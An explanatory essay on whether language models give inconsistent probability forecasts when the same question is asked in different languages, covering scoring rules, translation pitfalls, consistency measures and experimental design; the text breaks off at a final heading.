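# Do Language Models Forecast Differently in Different Languages?

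## What a forecast is and what changes when the question is translated

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these models in many languages about elections, prices and wars, and the models reply with probabilities. This is a form of judgemental forecasting, which means estimating a probability by weighing history, news and general knowledge. Statistical forecasting instead extends a long series of past measurements.

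In an invented example, an analyst asks a model in English, "Will Brazil's central bank cut its main interest rate before 30 June 2027?" The model answers 30%. A colleague asks the same model the same question in Chinese (巴西央行会在2027年6月30日之前下调基准利率吗？) and gets 60%. Their firm has a loan in Brazil, and it would fix the interest rate now if it relied on the first answer but wait for the cut if it relied on the second. Each of them has seen only one number and has no reason to suspect that the other exists. Both questions are about the same event, which cannot be both 30% and 60% likely on the same information.

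### How a model arrives at a percentage

A model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, in which it learns how words tend to follow one another in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers users, including whether it follows instructions, how cautious its answers sound and what it declines to discuss. The date at which the training text ends is called the knowledge cut-off. A forecast is a probability or other number that a model gives for an outcome that is not in the information available to it, so the event may already have happened. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used such past events, testing models on 914 questions that opened after the models' cut-off and supplying only news from before the date of each simulated forecast.

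A forecasting prompt can be long. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, published the prompt for its own forecasting bots in its report on a spring 2026 tournament. In the prompt, the model plays a professional forecaster at a job interview. The prompt includes the question, some background, the exact conditions for a Yes, a summary of recent news and today's date. The model must first write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It must then end its answer with a line of the form "Probability: ZZ%". The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight because the world mostly changes slowly. If this advice comes out slightly stronger in a Chinese translation, the model's forecast may change for that reason alone.

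A model often gives different numbers when the same prompt is repeated, even without translation. At each step it computes a token probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Suppose the model has reached the end of its answer on Brazil and assigns a token probability of 50% to "30", 30% to "35" and 20% to "40". At temperature 1 the software uses those probabilities unchanged. At temperature *T* it raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to total 100%, so "30" comes up about 66% of the time at 0.5 and about 42% at 2. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token. When the model reasons before answering, chance also affects the reasoning, since one different word near the start can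 lead to a different argument.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, asked each question five times at the default temperature and averaged the answers. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, set the temperature to 0 to get a repeatable answer. The second method takes less compute, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different answer. When two answers are nearly tied, the model can give one in English and the other in Chinese, so a comparison between languages needs repeated runs as well as a checked translation.

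The Brazil example also contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The stated probability, 30%, is the forecast about the interest rate that the model writes in its answer. The token probability, 50%, is the chance that the model writes "30" as its next word. Researchers can also get a forecast from token probabilities by asking for a single word, Yes or No. If Yes has a token probability of 45% and No 15%, with the rest spread over other words, the implied forecast is 45 / (45 + 15), or 75%. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities. It is also harder to apply in Chinese, which has no single equivalent of "yes". The natural reply to the question above is 会 ("will") or 不会 ("will not"), so the researcher has to decide which tokens to count.

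### Scoring a forecast

One outcome cannot show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, but over many questions, events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, Karkar and Chopra sort forecasts into bins by confidence and calculate the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

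The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² across forecasts, where *f* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. If Brazil's central bank cuts the rate, the English answer of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the Chinese answer of 60% scores 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.09 and 0.36. If three of ten similar questions turn out Yes, answering 30% every time gives an average of 0.21, and answering 60% every time gives 0.30. In general, for events that happen with frequency *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is uncertainty that no choice of *f* removes, and the second is the penalty for missing the frequency. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true probability, which is what Halawi and colleagues mean when they call the score strictly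 proper.

A model can be well calibrated in two languages and still give different answers in each. Suppose that in English it gives 30% to all ten questions, and three come true. In Chinese it gives 60% to five of them, including those three, and 0% to the other five. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they differ on every question. Their Brier scores also differ (0.21 in English, 0.12 in Chinese), but the Brier score measures accuracy, so agreement has to be measured separately.

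All of this assumes that everyone knows which outcome the probability refers to. Karkar and Chopra asked four models for a YES or NO and a confidence between 0 and 1, and their formula treats the confidence as the chance of Yes. One of their examples, a NO with 0.34, fits that reading, but they describe another, a NO with 0.85, as high confidence, evidently in No. Mixed readings would explain how GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was right on 88% of 25 geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If each number had been on the same side of 50% as its answer, the 22 right answers would have scored at most 0.25 each and the three wrong ones at most 1, for an average no worse than 0.34. A translator who renders "confidence" with a word closer to "chance" could switch a model from one reading to the other, and the change would look like a difference in what the model expects.

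### Six things that can vary

The colleague who asked about Brazil in Chinese probably changed more than the question. A Chinese question tends to bring a Chinese answer, it may bring Chinese reasoning, and if the system searches the web it may bring Chinese news. Two more things slip in when people compare, say, a Chinese model's view of Taiwan with an American model's view of Brazil: the country that the question concerns and the country of the model's developer. Prompt language refers only to the language in which the user puts the question to the model. An experiment that changes it and nothing else would look like this:

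| What can vary | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | English | Chinese |
| Language of the answer | English | English |
| Language of the model's reasoning | English | English |
| Language of supplied news | English | English |
| Country the question concerns | Brazil | Brazil |
| Country of the developer | United States | United States (same model) |

The second run is hard to arrange because a model does not always keep the languages separate as the researcher intends. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), which is not about forecasting, combined an English prompt with transcripts of psychiatric interviews in other languages. The explanations were mostly in English, but for the Spanish transcripts, 9 of 57 were entirely in Spanish. Worked examples give a researcher some control over the language the model reasons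 in. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in several languages, the prompt could pair a Russian question with an English solution to get the model to reason in English about the next Russian question.

Adding news to a prompt can change how a model interprets the question. Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether applications for "MATS" would open in March. Without news, it took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered Yes. With up to ten news snippets added, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered No. The question was in English both times. If a question in Chinese leads to a search in Chinese, the model reads different articles, and these may change the forecast, rather than the language of the question.

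The last two factors in the table, the country a question is about and the country of the model's developer, can vary without any change in language. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) gave two models the same task for 22 countries. Each prompt named a country and a 30-day period and asked whether deaths in armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level. An effect of the developer's country appeared in Lu's experiment, where two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered. Lu attributes this to censorship in DeepSeek's official service. The questions came from Metaculus and were in English, so prompt language cannot have been the cause.

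The combined effect of these changes matters to the firm with the Brazilian loan, because its staff will keep asking questions in their own languages and reading the answers. A researcher who wants to know why the forecasts differ has to separate the effects of the individual changes.

### How well models forecast now

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as professional forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), though four of the ten individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap between the teams was 20.03 points.

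Other contests have had similar results. When *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously updated test of forecasting, superforecasters (people with a long record of accurate forecasts) clearly beat the best model. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and the institute extrapolates from there. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political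 questions.

Language models' forecasts have improved quickly. In the 2024 tests by Halawi and colleagues, most models without access to news did about as well as, or worse than, answering 50% to every question. The best of them scored 0.208. A system with news search and further training scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the human crowd. A year later, Lu measured 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 with news supplied, but on different questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

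The best scores come from elaborate systems. According to its maker, the winner of the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament ran several news searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Someone who types one question into a chat window is using a simpler system and cannot assume it will be as accurate, whatever the language.

### The languages of the benchmarks

These results come almost entirely from questions in English. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark built from Metaculus questions, contains only English questions and forecasts because Metaculus uses English, and it lists a multilingual version as future work. The Metaculus bots all work from the English prompt described above. ForecastBench draws on nine sources, including Metaculus, the betting site Polymarket and a database of armed conflicts, and its sample questions are in English even when they concern protests in Niger. *FutureWorld*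 (2026) also has English prompt templates. Its Yes-or-No format asks for a choice between A and B rather than a probability, so it would show an effect of changing the language only if the answer flipped.

The closest to an exception is *FutureX* (2025), which a team led by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance built on 195 websites, including the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, the car review site Dongchedi and the film-ticketing service Maoyan. Its sample questions are still in English. To answer one about which films will be in Maoyan's top ten on a given day, an agent with web search may have to read a Chinese page. Such a question tests whether a system can use Chinese evidence to answer in English, but a high score on *FutureX* does not show how the same system would answer if the question were also in Chinese.

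## When two answers count as the same forecast

Most people would say that a model has made a mistake if it gives a cut in Brazil's interest rate a 30% chance in English and a 60% chance in Chinese. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. The Chinese question states the same proposition as the English question.
2. The model has the same evidence when it answers in either language.
3. A probability should depend only on the proposition and the evidence.

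If all three are true, the two probabilities should match. For many everyday questions, at least one is false, so the answers can differ without any error of judgement.

### Whether the translation states the same proposition

Translators normally assume that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. *Kripkes puzzle about belief*, a philosophy handout, calls this the "translation principle". For a forecasting question, it means that the English and Chinese versions must always resolve the same way. A small mistranslation can prevent this. If the question is whether a central bank will cut its rate "by 30 June", the deadline includes 30 June, but a translator might write 6月30日之前, which a reader could take to exclude that day. If the bank then cut its rate on 30 June, the English question would resolve Yes and the Chinese one No.

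Words for probability are especially hard to translate exactly. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) reports 4,400 answers in English, French, German, Mandarin and Arabic from people who drew grids of icons to show how probable an expression sounded to them. They drew lower probabilities for translations of "likely" and "probably" than for the English words, in some cases below 50%. Only five of the expressions showed no significant difference between languages. These results concern people, but they are a reason to ask models for a number and to keep such words out of the prompt. If "likely" in an English news summary about a rate cut becomes 可能 in the Chinese version, which can also mean "possible", the Chinese prompt contains weaker evidence.

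A larger problem is that a question may not specify a country. Asked "Will the economy shrink next year?", a model may assume the United States when the question is in English and South Korea when it is in Korean. Forecasts of 20% and 45% could then both be right. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages, including "When does the tax year end?" Outside English, 50% of responses included the American answer. The rate would have been 26% if the responses had reflected the countries where each language is spoken, since some of those countries share the American answer. One response to a question in French about when the constitution was signed gave the date of the US Constitution. A model's default country may therefore change with the language or stay American, and the user may not notice in either case.

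Even a careful translation can change the question. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to render "parliament" in Hebrew as פרלמנט rather than כנסת (Knesset), the name of Israel's parliament. "Knesset" might sound more natural to an Israeli reader, but it would turn a general question into one about Israel. In a forecasting study, it is safer to name the country, institution and date in every language.

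*MAPLE* (2026) tests whether a model changes its answer when the place changes. Its ambiguous questions name no place, so the model must take it from the surrounding context. A test of consistency instead needs questions whose correct answer stays the same. Naming the place removes the ambiguity, but a model may still fall back on its usual answers. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added a line such as "Locale: Mexico", models still made mistakes. Among models that got more than 70% of answers right, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their remaining errors.

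### Whether the model has the same evidence

The language of a question is evidence about the person asking. Someone who asks in Korean whether it will rain tomorrow is probably in South Korea, so a forecast for Seoul is a better guess than one for Chicago. But the language doesn't establish where the person is. French is an official language in 29 countries, and a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or Los Angeles.

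Once the question names Brazil's central bank, the asker's location has very little bearing on the answer. Moving from 30% to 60% multiplies the odds by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. By Bayes' rule, the language justifies that change only if a question in Chinese is 3.5 times as likely to be asked when the bank is going to cut rates as when it is not. An effect that large is hard to believe, though Chinese investors may take more interest in Brazil when a cut is near.

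A more serious difficulty is that a model does not recall the same things in every language. Its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are the same whichever language the user writes in. But *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in recall even for facts that appear in Wikipedia in all 13 languages tested. Direct questions got a correct answer 66.5% of the time in English, 43.3% in Arabic and 37.3% in Chinese.

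The models already had much of the knowledge they seemed to lack. When the prompt told a model to consider where a fact came from and then reason in a language of its choice, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with only about 7 points when the model reasoned in the language of the question. In a related result, *Where's Waldo?* (2026) reports that models recover a fact more often when the question is in the language of the document that contains it.

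These experiments used questions about established facts, but forecasts depend on such facts too. Suppose a model recalls in English, but not in Chinese, that Brazil's central bank has just raised its rate three times in a row. Its Chinese forecast may still be sensible given what it recalled.

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a man in a similar position. Pierre comes to believe in France that "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to London, does not realise that it is the city he heard about, and concludes in English that "London is not pretty". He reasons well enough in each language but has not connected the two beliefs. If he did, he would change his mind about one of them.

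Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on what counts as evidence. If evidence means everything stored in the model, it is the same in both languages, and the model has failed to use all of it. If evidence means only what the model retrieves while answering, it differs between languages, and each forecast may be reasonable. The firm with the Brazilian loan wants a forecast that uses everything stored in the model, so the mismatch is still a fault for its purposes. To test the model's judgement separately from its memory, a researcher can supply the same background and news, in the same language, with both versions of the question.

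### Whether a probability may depend on anything else

The usual defence of the third premise involves betting. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, measured the strength of a belief by the bets a person would accept. On this account, a bettor can make a "book" against anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability by offering a set of bets that the person accepts but is certain to lose money on overall.

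A model that gives different answers in different languages exposes its users to the same trick. Suppose it now puts the chance of a rate cut in Brazil at 62% in English and 50% in Chinese, and two desks at a firm trade at those prices. The contract pays one dollar if the bank cuts. A trader buys a contract from the Chinese-speaking desk for 50 cents and sells one to the English-speaking desk for 62 cents. If the bank cuts, the dollar the trader collects on the first contract covers the dollar owed on the second. If it does not, neither contract pays. The firm loses 12 cents to the trader whatever the bank does.

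Evidence rarely points to a single number, so two good forecasters could read the same news and reasonably say 50% and 62%. The same gap is still a problem for a firm that relies on one system, because that system gives both answers at the same time. Models do not place bets and may not have beliefs, but the argument does not depend on either, since the loss falls on the people who act on the answers.

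Even if no trader exploits the gap between the two answers, users who see only one of them do worse on average than users who see the mean forecast, 56%. If the bank cuts, the English answer has a Brier score of 0.1444 and the Chinese answer 0.25, an average of 0.1972, while the mean forecast scores 0.1936. The difference of 0.0036 is the same if the bank does not cut, because it always equals the square of half the gap.

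The loss is small for answers of 62% and 50%. For the original answers of 30% and 60%, it is 0.0225, three-quarters of the gap between Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system and the human crowd.

### Consistency and adaptation in medicine

Medical researchers disagree about whether a model should give the same answer in every language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) divides the literature into two stances. Supporters of consistency hold that correct answers rest on scientific knowledge and do not depend on language. They often test models on questions translated from one language, keeping the original answers, so any different answer counts as an error. Supporters of adaptation hold that a correct answer can depend on the asker's culture and health system.

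Some strong examples support adaptation. American guidelines for osteoporosis combine bone density with a risk tool of about 10 variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age. In another case that Bui and colleagues describe, a chatbot gave dietary advice to women in India, and a benchmark marked the advice wrong because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

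Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Among them, 61% of researchers in natural language processing, 54% of medical professionals and only 19% of anthropologists supported consistency, the view that language should make no difference. The team then gave 11 models the same choice and told each to answer as a member of one of these professions. Answering as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time when prompted in English and 69% when prompted in German.

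Only some of the reasons for adapting medical advice carry over to forecasts:

- **Local rules and practices.** These matter when the question leaves the country open. "Will my operation happen this year?" depends on the health system. A question about a named hospital and a fixed date has one answer, whoever asks it.
- **Local knowledge.** Chinese sources may well improve a forecast about a Chinese company. But they improve it for everyone, so a person asking in English should get the benefit too.
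- **Values.** People may disagree about whether a reform has "succeeded". The question then needs a definition of success, such as a given fall in unemployment, after which values no longer affect the probability.
- **Communication.** This reason carries over in full. A model can explain more about Brazil's central bank to a reader in Seoul than to one in São Paulo, and choose different comparisons, while giving both the same number.

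When a question is fully specified, the case for consistent answers across languages is much stronger in forecasting than in medicine. A patient may want advice that suits local treatment, but a central bank will make the same decision whatever language the question is asked in.

### Simple measures of agreement

Even when two answers should match, researchers have to decide how close they must be. Requiring equal numbers is too strict, because a model often gives different numbers when the same prompt is repeated in one language. A tolerance of, for example, 5 percentage points is easy to understand, but it treats a move from 50% to 55% like a move from 1% to 6%, which makes the event six times as likely. With more than two languages, a tolerance can also give conflicting results. If a model gives 50% in English, 54% in Chinese and 58% in Arabic, the Chinese answer is within 5 points of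 both others, but the English and Arabic answers are 8 points apart. A study of several languages should therefore report the largest gap as well as the average.

Another option is to check whether both forecasts fall on the same side of 50%. This suits a user who acts on whichever of Yes or No is more likely. But it counts 51% and 99% as agreement, and 49% and 51% as disagreement. It also misses the difference between 10% and 40%, which matters a great deal to someone buying insurance.

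*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for voting choices in Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the votes, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%.

Such percentages can mislead when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Qwen and Grok each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of votes. But Grok said Yes to between 6% and 17% of proposals, depending on the language, while Qwen said Yes to about half. If a model's answers in the four languages were unrelated, they would still all match on about 61% of votes at Grok's rates and 12% at Qwen's, so Qwen's 83.3% is much stronger evidence of consistency. The same applies to forecasts, because a model that expects little to change will say No to most questions in every language.

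Another measure compares rankings. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) ranks the options in a multiple-choice question by the probability the model gives them, then calculates Spearman's rank correlation between two languages. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical. With only Yes and No to rank, the correlation shows only whether both forecasts are on the same side of 50%. With more options it captures more, but it still ignores the size of the gaps between probabilities. In an election with four candidates, a model might give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in English and 85%, 10%, 4% and 1% in Chinese. The correlation would be 1, although the English forecast describes an open race and the Chinese forecast a strong favorite.

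Comparing rankings across many questions has a similar weakness. If a model's Chinese forecasts were always 20 points below its English ones, the two rankings would still match perfectly. The comparison therefore can't show whether models expect less change in one language.

### Disagreement as a trader's profit

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) turn the betting argument into a measure. They ask a model logically related questions and calculate the guaranteed profit a trader could make from its answers. One of their ten checks uses paraphrases, two wordings of a question that must resolve the same way. A translation is a paraphrase in another language, so the same formula applies.

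With fixed prices, a trader could repeat the 12-cent deal and make unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market maker whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *b* makes a profit of ln(*b*/*a*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) dollars if it does not. The trader moves both prices to the common value that gives the highest guaranteed profit.

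With 62% and 50%, that value is 56.1%. If the bank cuts its rate, the trader loses 0.100 on the price that went down and gains 0.115 on the price that went up. If the bank does not cut, the trader gains 0.145 and loses 0.130. The profit is about 0.015 in both cases, or 1.5 cents. For any two forecasts *p* and *q* of the same event, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

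V is zero when the two forecasts are equal. As they move apart, it rises faster near 0% and 100% than near 50%. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent when V reaches 0.01. Forecasts of 50% and 60% just reach that threshold, as do forecasts of 1% and 4%. The table applies the measure to five pairs of forecasts.

| English | Chinese | Gap in points | Same side of 50%? | Average Brier loss against the mean | Guaranteed profit (V) |
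|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 52% | 4 | No | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 62% | 50% | 12 | 50% is on neither side | 0.0036 | 0.015 |
| 1% | 13% | 12 | Yes | 0.0036 | 0.073 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | No | 0.0225 | 0.095 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 | Yes | 0.0225 | 0.135 |

The two 12-point gaps have the same Brier loss, but V is about five times as large for 1% and 13% as for the other pair. Which measure is better depends on the use. The difference between 1% and 13% matters a great deal to an insurer who covers rare disasters, but not to someone who will act only if the chance is above 50%.

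The formula also works for more than two languages. The trader's best common price, in log-odds, is then the average of the forecasts' log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The formula gives a single score for answers in, say, English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean, without treating English as the standard.

Paleka and colleagues offer a second measure, which allows for random variation in forecasts. It assumes a forecaster who simulates the future a fixed number of times and reports how often the event occurs. Such estimates vary most around 50%. For two translations with forecasts *p* and *q*, the measure comes to the gap between them divided by √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)), so a given gap again counts for more near the extremes. The researchers choose the number of simulations, so the measure does not estimate how much a real model's answers vary from run to run.

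In their tests on paraphrased questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini crossed the 0.01 threshold for 56% of pairs. Although o1-mini is an older model, the result shows that rewording a question within one language can change a forecast substantially, so comparisons between languages call for caution.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Some measures compare the full distribution of answers a model gives when a researcher repeats a question. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) does this with cross-entropy, −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the shares of answer *y* in two distributions. Cross-entropy is large when answers that are common in the first distribution are rare in the second. The method can compare each language with English or with the answers from all languages combined. Cross-entropy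 also falls when a model becomes more certain of a shared answer, so it mixes agreement with confidence. This is a drawback for forecasts, though it may be acceptable for mathematics problems with one correct answer.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, give a more general definition, which they use as the basis of a training method. Start with a prompt in English and note how likely the model is to give each possible answer. Then translate the prompt into Chinese, let the model answer in Chinese, and translate the answers back into English. The model is consistent if the two distributions of English answers are close, and if the same is true starting from Chinese. In symbols, the condition for a prompt *x*₁ in language 1 is

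D_f( π₁(· | *x*₁) ‖ [τ₂₁ ♯ π₂ ♯ τ₁₂]^*T* (· | *x*₁) ) ≤ ε.

Here π₁ and π₂ are the model's distributions of answers in the two languages, τ₁₂ translates from language 1 to language 2, τ₂₁ translates back, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The sign ♯ joins the steps, which run from right to left. The f-divergence D_f measures how far apart two distributions π and ν are. It is the sum of ν(*y*) · *f*(π(*y*)/ν(*y*)) over all answers *y*, where *f* is convex and *f*(1) = 0, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

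Liu and colleagues call the exponent *T* a temperature, but they raise each probability to the power *T* rather than 1/*T*, so a higher *T* makes the most likely answers even more likely. The definition only requires that some positive *T* brings the distributions close enough.

They allow this freedom because each of the three steps (translating, answering and translating back) involves chance, so the round trip usually spreads its probability over more answers than a direct question does. They include the tolerance ε because sentences with the same meaning can have very different token probabilities in two languages, partly due to wording and how the software splits text into tokens. In one of their examples, Google's Gemma 3 model gave "Paris." a probability of 0.8991 after "The capital of France is" and 0.1283 after "Die Hauptstadt Frankreichs ist". This gap doesn't show that the model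 is unsure of the French capital in German, since the rest of the probability may have gone to other ways of continuing the sentence. A rule requiring equal token probabilities would count the gap as a serious inconsistency.

The free exponent, however, can hide large differences between forecasts. Liu and colleagues do not apply their definition to yes-or-no forecasts, but suppose the model's forecast is its probability of answering Yes, translation is perfect, and the forecast is 90% in English and 60% in Chinese. The odds are then 90/10 = 9 in English and 60/40 = 1.5 in Chinese. Raising the Chinese probabilities to the power *T* changes the odds to 1.5^*T*, which equals 9 when *T* = ln 9 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.42. The Chinese forecast becomes 90% and the divergence is zero. In the other direction, *T* ≈ 0.18 turns 90% into 60%. The model is therefore perfectly consistent under the definition, although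 V for the same pair is 0.135, more than 13 times the threshold of Paleka and colleagues.

The same calculation applies to any two forecasts on the same side of 50%, even 51% and 99%. How strongly the model prefers the right answer may not matter for a question about the capital of France, but a user who asks for a forecast wants to know whether the probability is 60% or 90%.

Written percentages raise the opposite problem. A distribution over pieces of text does not reflect that "30%" is closer to "31%" than to "90%". If a model always wrote "30%" in English and "31%" in Chinese, the two distributions would have no answer in common, and no choice of *T* would change that.

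Comparing the probabilities of the outcomes (the bank cuts or it does not) with *T* fixed at 1 avoids both problems. The measure V already does this. It equals −2 ln(1 − D_f) with *f*(*t*) = 1 − √*t*, so it is an increasing function of an f-divergence between two forecasts and does not allow their sharpness to be adjusted.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use RankC, which compares how the model ranks a fixed list of answers in each language. They do not calculate the divergence, because that would mean adding up probabilities over every possible piece of text. They also warn that strictly enforcing consistency could erase legitimate differences between cultures.

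### Agreement and accuracy

A model can be consistent and wrong. One that answers 50% to every question in every language has a V of zero, and Paleka and colleagues point out that it would also pass several of their other checks. In their tests, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but for paraphrases the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.57 on one set of questions and only 0.13 on another. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its own answers to be more consistent, but its accuracy did not reliably improve.

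Some researchers build accuracy into the measure. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) calculates what share of the claims that a model judges correctly in English it also judges correctly in another language. This gives no credit for being wrong in both languages, but it also ignores claims that the model gets wrong only in English, so it cannot show where English is the weaker language. *MultiLoKo* (2025) treats the two languages equally. It takes the questions that a model answers correctly in at least one language and calculates the share that it answers correctly in both. Even the best models it tested scored below 50%.

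Diskind and colleagues separate agreement from accuracy in a different way. More accurate models will agree more often simply because correct answers match, so the researchers sort pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. They use the original method's rate of agreement in each group to calculate how much agreement the new method, reasoning in many languages, should show given its own mix of right and wrong answers. The new method produced 6 points more agreement than this calculation predicted.

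A single forecast of 30% or 60% is neither right nor wrong, so it does not fit into these groups. A study can instead report the Brier score in each language next to the gap between the forecasts. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 30% of the time, and a model gives it a 30% chance in English and 80% in Chinese. The model's expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.46, an average of 0.335. If training then moved the English forecast to 80%, the two languages would agree, but the average score would worsen to 0.46.

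## How to tell an effect of language from noise and translation

When a model gives an event a 30% chance in English and 60% in Chinese, the gap may come from the language of the prompt, but it may also come from chance variation, the translation or the language the model reasoned in. A good test removes these other causes where it can and measures the effect of those that remain.

### Questions and translations

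The outcomes should fall after the training cut-off of every model in the test, because models can remember details of older questions. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models how likely 675 cancer trials were to run to completion. In a separate check, Fezzi removed each trial's title and registry number, and the models still supplied the exact registry number for between 43% and 69% of the trials. GPT-5.5 ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 84% of the time among the 675 trials, but only 65% of the time among 136 other trials whose status became final after its cut-off. Those 136 trials may also have been harder to predict.

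Memorized outcomes are a particular problem when comparing languages. Diskind and colleagues found that models recall facts better in English than in Chinese, so a model might remember a rate decision in English but have to guess it in Chinese. Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents this. Researchers can measure how far the forecasts differ between languages immediately, and see which language's were more accurate once the questions resolve.

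Each question needs at least two independent translations. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in 16 languages, used one fixed translation per language, all produced by the same model. As the paper acknowledges, its estimates therefore combine the effect of the language with the effect of the particular wording. With two translations, a researcher can check whether the gap between languages remains when the translator changes.

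To check a translation, a second translator turns it back into English without seeing the original. If "by 30 June" comes back as "before 30 June", the deadline may have moved. An exact match is too strict a test, though. In *Clash of Languages*, only about 47% of the short phrases came back word for word, and many of the others came back as synonyms, while an AI judge gave 88.9% of the translations its top score for equivalence. The check can also miss errors if one model translates in both directions, because the model may reverse its own mistake on the way back. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) tested for this by having other models do the return translation, and also compared the results with professional translations.

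Human translators need not cost much. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, spent a total of $125 on experienced translators for its survey questions in every target language.

### Wording, instructions and reasoning

Rewording a question can change a model's answers even when the language stays the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) translated English test questions into Spanish and back. Three models trained only on English scored 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower on the reworded version of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday scenes continue. On another reworded test, their scores rose slightly.

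The researcher therefore needs several wordings of each question in English and several in Chinese. Suppose English and Chinese forecasts differ by 9 points on average, but two English wordings of the same question differ by 7. Wording could then explain most of the 9-point gap.

The language of the instructions matters too. If a long forecasting prompt like the one Metaculus uses stays in English, a "Chinese" prompt may contain only one Chinese sentence. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compared English instructions with instructions in the language of the question. With English instructions, accuracy and consistency were slightly lower, and accuracy varied significantly more between languages. A forecasting study should test both, because studies that use different instruction languages may find language effects of different sizes.

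If the model's reasoning is visible, the researcher should record what language it is in. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that reasoning models sometimes switch to English or Chinese partway through, so an English question and a Korean question could both lead to English reasoning. The language of the reasoning can matter even when its content does not change. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted reasoning written in Swahili or Telugu into prompts in other languages. Models usually answered more accurately when that reasoning was first translated into English.

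To separate the effects of input language and reasoning language, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) paired moral dilemmas in English and Chinese with reasoning in each language. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, partly because a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter. But the Chinese reasoning may also have skipped steps. If so, an apparent effect of reasoning language could come from how thoroughly the model reasoned.

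All the prompts should run over the same few days, in random order. Fezzi collected answers twice within about a week, and in that time Google began serving a newer Gemini model under the same name. If the English runs had come first and the Chinese runs second, the update would have looked like an effect of language.

### Crossing countries with languages

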